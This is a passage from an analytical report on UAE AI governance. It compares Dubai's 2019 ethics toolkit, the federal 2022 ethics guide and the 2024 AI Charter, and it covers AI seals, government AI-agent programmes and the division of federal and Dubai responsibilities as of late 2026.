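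The open licence on Dubai's tool requires credit to Digital Dubai, but the AI Office's page gives none. If the AI Office relied on that licence, it seems not to have met the main condition. But the owner of a text can also give permission privately, on any terms, and Digital Dubai may well have done so, since it helped produce the federal version. The missing credit is therefore not enough to show that the AI Office broke the licence.

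It is also unclear why the credit is missing. The UAE National Program for Artificial Intelligence had earlier named the toolkit's publisher in its *AI Guide* and called Smart Dubai's approach "especially innovative". By 2022, federal officials may have wanted a document that all seven emirates could regard as their own, or they may have thought the council's name was enough credit for Dubai's share of the work.

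It could also have been an oversight, as the ethics guide shows signs of hasty editing. Its bibliography lists the UNESCO recommendation twice, and the link for an entry on the OECD leads to an IEEE document. The published file also contains a designer's notes about moving text and extending a line.

### The AI Office's other guides

The ethics guide was one of several that the AI Office published. Song lists a 2021 guide to deepfakes, which explains how people can protect themselves and report fakes to the authorities. In 2023 the office added a framework for adopting AI in government services and a guide to generative AI for government entities. Song mentions a Dubai source only for the ethics guide.

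In the ethics guide, the AI Office also announced that it was developing both rules for how federal bodies buy AI systems and the seal of approval for ethical AI companies that the national strategy had promised about four years earlier.

The AI Office called the ethics guide a "living document" and said it would revise it, but no second edition appears to have followed. The next federal statement of AI principles, *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE AI Office, 2024), was a separate and much shorter document. *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (UAE AI Office, 2025), a white paper, uses the guide's definition of bias in its glossary, but this is poor evidence that anyone had returned to the guide, since the definition originally came from a dictionary.

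## What did the 2024 Charter change, and which level of government now does what?

The Charter gave the UAE a short, Cabinet-approved statement of AI values, but it added few practical instructions to those Dubai and the AI Office had already written. It also left the division of work between the federal and Dubai governments largely unchanged. As of late 2026, the federal government sets national direction and handles AI diplomacy, each government runs AI in its own departments, and both offer ethics guidance that is voluntary for most organisations.

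### Twelve principles in four pages

Some sources date the Charter to June 2024 and others to July because the government issued it in two steps. The Cabinet approved it on 10 June, according to Dubai Protocol's *Chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, UAE Cabinet reviews achievements* (2024). The AI Office launched it publicly on 30 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The document itself, the UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has four pages after a cover dated "July 2024".

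Six of the twelve principles cover familiar topics: safety, algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency, human oversight, and governance and accountability. Three concern how people and machines relate: human-machine ties, human commitment, and "peaceful coexistence with AI". The rest are technological excellence, public awareness of AI, and compliance with treaties and laws.

Most of the principles describe what the country wants rather than what a developer should do. On transparency, for example, the UAE "seeks to create a clear understanding of AI", but the AI Office does not specify what anyone should disclose. The safety principle comes closest to an instruction, as it calls for "the highest safety standards", without naming any, and encourages people to modify or remove risky systems. The principle of technological excellence is closer to industrial policy than to ethics, since it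 aims to make the UAE more competitive.

The principle of peaceful coexistence may partly restore Dubai's call to plan for increasingly intelligent systems, which the federal ethics guide had dropped, but it is one sentence long and contains no plan.

### Less practical than the earlier codes

| | Dubai toolkit, 2019 | Federal ethics guide, 2022 | Charter, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 4 | 8 | 12 |
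| Detailed guidelines | For one principle | For all eight | None |
| Self-assessment tool with a score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope | Government bodies, their AI suppliers, interested individuals | AI that makes or informs significant decisions | Any development or use of AI |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

For example, under the federal ethics guide, the bank that uses AI to decide on loan applications should tell applicants about the AI system and give them a way to challenge its decision. The Charter's principles on bias, transparency and human oversight are also relevant, but none of them covers notices or appeals, so a bank trying to follow the Charter would still need the guide to know what to do.

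The Charter refers only to the national strategy, though, not to the federal guide or Dubai's toolkit. It also has none of the wording that the guide shares with Dubai's documents, such as "significant decisions" or "as explainable as technically possible", and explainability is not among its principles. So nothing in the text suggests that Dubai's influence on the guide carried over to the Charter.

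Soon after the Charter's launch, Zil Rehman of the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in the firm's *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing* that the Charter did not explain any enforcement mechanism or penalties. He expected further developments "in the foreseeable future" and advised businesses to work out which principles applied to them. Two years later, the UAE government's web page on the Charter, dated 30 June 2026, still described no enforcement mechanism. The government expects the Charter to bring more investment, better public services and a higher place in global rankings, among other outcomes.

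### The Charter in foreign policy

The Charter's clearest effect so far has been on diplomacy. In October 2024 the Cabinet approved an official position on international AI policy, which the foreign ministry's technology office had developed with the AI Office (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Cabinet approves UAE's stance on AI Policy*, 2024). *UAE Position on AI Policy* (UAE government, 2024), the text of this position, is dated September and calls itself "an extension" of the Charter.

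It makes five foreign-policy commitments. The UAE will take part in the forums that shape AI standards, support international alliances on AI, and use AI research to promote peace. The UAE also favours rules that would hold states accountable for developing AI tools meant to harm or destabilise other countries. It wants "checkpoints" inside AI tools so that governments can verify that they meet ethical standards and act on violations.

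Six principles follow, with the acronym ACCESS: advancement, collaboration, community, ethics, sustainability and safety. The ethics principle mostly summarizes the federal ethics guide. The summary gives the number of principles in the guide as eight but lists nine, apparently because it splits "robust and secure" into two. Its inclusion shows that the government still treated the guide as current after issuing the Charter. The document mentions the Dubai Future Foundation as a contributor to innovation, but does not mention Dubai's toolkit.

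*AI in the UAE* (2025), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes both the Charter and the guide as non-binding, but adds that the international policy makes adherence to the country's AI standards an enforcement priority. That seems too strong, because the policy supports accountability in general terms and creates no regulator, inspection or penalty.

### How Dubai responded

Saeed Al Falasi, director of the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, told Zawya the day after the Cabinet's decision that Dubai would abide by the Charter and work with it. The emirate launched the centre in 2023 to spread AI through its public sector.

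In the same interview, Al Falasi said that nobody will abide by a framework unless it becomes law, and that this was "exactly where we're heading". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, since the Charter is not a law. He had been discussing data governance, so he may have meant rules on data rather than on ethics. On timing, he said only that people could expect "something very soon".

Within a year, in April 2025, Digital Dubai and the Dubai Future Foundation launched the AI Policy for Government Entities, which sets one governance framework for all of Dubai's departments. Dubai Media Office reported that the policy grew out of commitments made at the event where Al Falasi had given his interview. Its principles are explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. The launch announcement does not mention the Charter, the federal guide or Dubai's own toolkit.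 Explainability and human-centricity resemble principles in the earlier codes, but both are too common in AI policy to show where Dubai got them.

Other parts of Dubai's programme were already under way when the Cabinet approved the Charter. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's Crown Prince, had launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence in April 2024. It supports the emirate's economic agenda, which aims for 100 billion dirhams a year from digital projects and a 50% rise in productivity. On 9 June, the day before the Charter's approval, he announced 22 chief AI officers to lead AI plans in government bodies. Dubai Future Foundation's *Dubai AI Week 2025* (2025) presents these appointments as part of the blueprint. Neither measure can have been a response to the Charter, and neither is known to refer to the toolkit or the federal guide.

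A training programme for all Dubai government staff now has a separate track that teaches the officers how to implement the 2025 policy, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce*.

### The rules one Dubai authority follows

The Dubai Culture and Arts Authority, an emirate body, draws on both federal and Dubai AI policy. Its one-page *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024) commits it to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to "laws, policies, and regulations" on AI in the UAE. The English text gives three examples: the federal UAE AI strategy, "the AI Ethics Guidelines", and an AI security policy from the Dubai Electronic Security Center.

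The ethics guidelines could be Dubai's or the federal government's, because the authority names the issuer of the security policy but not of the guidelines. The wording slightly favours Dubai, since Smart Dubai used the heading "AI Ethics Guidelines" in its toolkit, while the federal title is "AI Ethics: Principles and Guidelines". But the same sentence is about rules in the UAE as a whole, which suggests the federal text. The difference would hardly matter for fairness or transparency, where the two texts overlap heavily, but it would matter for privacy and sustainability, on which only the federal guide has detailed advice.

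The Arabic version lists the strategy, the security policy and related cybersecurity policies, but omits the ethics guidelines. Since the guidelines appear in only one language, they were probably not the main guide for the authority's staff. Neither version mentions the Charter, although the authority dated its policy December 2024, six months after Al Falasi's promise. The policy itself does commit staff to fairness, transparency and accountability, and to assessing the risks of each system and reviewing the policy every year.

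### Two seals of approval

In December 2022, the AI Office was still developing UAI, the national strategy's seal for AI companies. In 2024, Rehman called the seal a key element of the strategy but described what it "would seek" to do, which suggests that companies could not yet obtain it. There is no sign of a launch since then.

Dubai introduced the Dubai AI Seal in January 2025 to verify that companies provide AI services in the emirate, according to *15 AI Use Cases in Government*, a publication on Dubai's AI portal. Assessors consider the nature and scope of a company's services, how many AI specialists it has, its partnerships, the maturity and impact of its projects, and data security.

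The federal seal would therefore certify a company's ethics as well as its quality, whereas most of the criteria for Dubai's seal measure whether a company is a substantial AI business. Dubai says its seal also promotes ethical standards, but a large firm with many engineers and government contracts would seem well placed to earn it whatever its record on bias. The published description does not require a score on Dubai's self-assessment tool, which would have been an obvious way to link the seal and the tool.

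### AI agents in both governments

Since 2025 both governments have put more visible effort into using AI than into writing principles for it. Much of this work involves agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence instead of only answering questions.

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced that AI agents would support half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching this target. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the government will train 80,000 federal employees and wants to halve the time that operations take. The government also wants to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its work by 90%, but the report does not explain how to measure this.

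At the same meeting the Cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build and run agents. The Cabinet also told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an AI assistant that the public can use from March 2027.

In September 2026, ministers approved an AI adviser for the Cabinet, according to Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The system consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, make recommendations and follow up on whether officials carry out decisions. Their role is advisory, and the report mentions no voting power.

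A system that recommends changes to legislation surely informs significant decisions, so the federal ethics guide should apply to it. But the guide, the Charter and Dubai's toolkit do not appear in the published accounts of the adviser, the agentic AI strategy or FedAI. Officials may still use the guide internally.

Dubai has a parallel programme. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reported in October that the Dubai Future Foundation would assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies. Sheikh Hamdan has approved 93 AI agents that Dubai expects will save 812,000 working hours and 151 million dirhams, according to Saseendran's *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* (2026).

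Digital Dubai has given different counts of the AI Dubai already runs. In November it said that more than 90 AI applications were operating in 20 government bodies, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Earlier in the year it claimed more than 100 AI systems under a framework it was testing internally, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*. The counts may differ because "systems" and "applications" are different units. The framework sorts AI projects by whether they serve staff or the public, and by whether they act or only retrieve information. Its announcement mentions "ethical and regulatory frameworks" but doesn't name a specific code.

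The federal target does not formally cover Dubai. Emarat Al Youm's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reported that Al Olama described it in October as a target for federal government services. But Dubai Police, an emirate body, had already reviewed a target of turning 50% of government processes into "self-executing operations", according to Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police maps out AI-driven digital transformation plan* (2026). The police may have adopted the federal figure, or Dubai may have set the same one. The leadership overlaps here too. Sheikh Hamdan, who is also a federal deputy prime minister, announced the first 17 companies to join FedAI.

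### Who does what in late 2026

| Task | Level | Main bodies or documents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National direction | Federal | Cabinet; Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | The strategy is a plan, not a law |
| Foreign policy on AI | Federal | Foreign ministry, with the AI Office until 2026 | No |
| Ethics guidance | Both | Dubai toolkit; federal ethics guide; Charter | No, unless a public body makes it compulsory for itself |
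| Data protection | Federal, with separate rules in the financial free zones | 2021 Personal Data Protection Law | Yes, but with little enforcement outside the free zones |
| AI security | Both | Dubai Electronic Security Center's AI policy; federal zero-trust policy | Apparently, within each government |
| Government procurement and deployment | Both, each for its own departments | Federal financial policies and FedAI; Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities | Yes for federal bodies; apparently for Dubai's |
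| Certification | Dubai, with a federal seal planned | Dubai AI Seal; UAI | No, a certificate rather than a rule |
| AI and personal data in the DIFC | Dubai free zone | DIFC data protection law and Regulation 10 | Yes |
| Driverless vehicles and AI in healthcare in Dubai | Dubai, alongside federal law | Roads and Transport Authority; Dubai Health Authority | Yes |

Some of these entries are very new. At its November meeting, the Cabinet approved the zero-trust policy, under which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting those already inside. It also added a section on AI procurement to the federal government's financial policies. That section may have come from the procurement rules the AI Office was developing in December 2022.

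Data protection is the weakest of the binding entries. Morgan Lewis points out that no authority has clear responsibility for supervising private companies under the 2021 data protection law. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) created the UAE Data Office and required the telecommunications regulator to support it for its first two years. Morgan Lewis expects the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which has absorbed the office, to finish the data protection law's missing regulations.

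The DIFC is further ahead in regulating AI. Its data protection law, as amended in 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*. The DIFC's data protection commissioner issues decisions and sanctions.

The UAE still has no general AI law, and a company would face no penalty just for ignoring the Charter. According to Al Tamimi's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the federation regulates AI through existing legislation such as the cybercrime law, the penal code and the civil code. A 2018 federal law also lets the Cabinet grant temporary licences to innovative projects that no existing rule covers. Dubai's most specific rules apply to single sectors. Under a 2023 law, for instance, nobody may operate a driverless vehicle on Dubai's roads without a licence from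 the Roads and Transport Authority, and Latham & Watkins notes that operators can be liable for damage.

The new federal authority could change this division, but its announced role at the emirate level is limited. Dubai Media Office reports that it will set standards for managing AI and data, and ensure compliance "across federal entities". For emirate-level projects, it will only ensure "alignment and integration" with federal ones. On that wording, it could order a federal ministry to follow a new AI standard but would have to persuade Digital Dubai to do so. Al Tamimi cautions that the authority's importance depends on its formal mandate. It was not yet clear whether that mandate would let it make and enforce rules, or how it would work with emirate and free-zone regulators.
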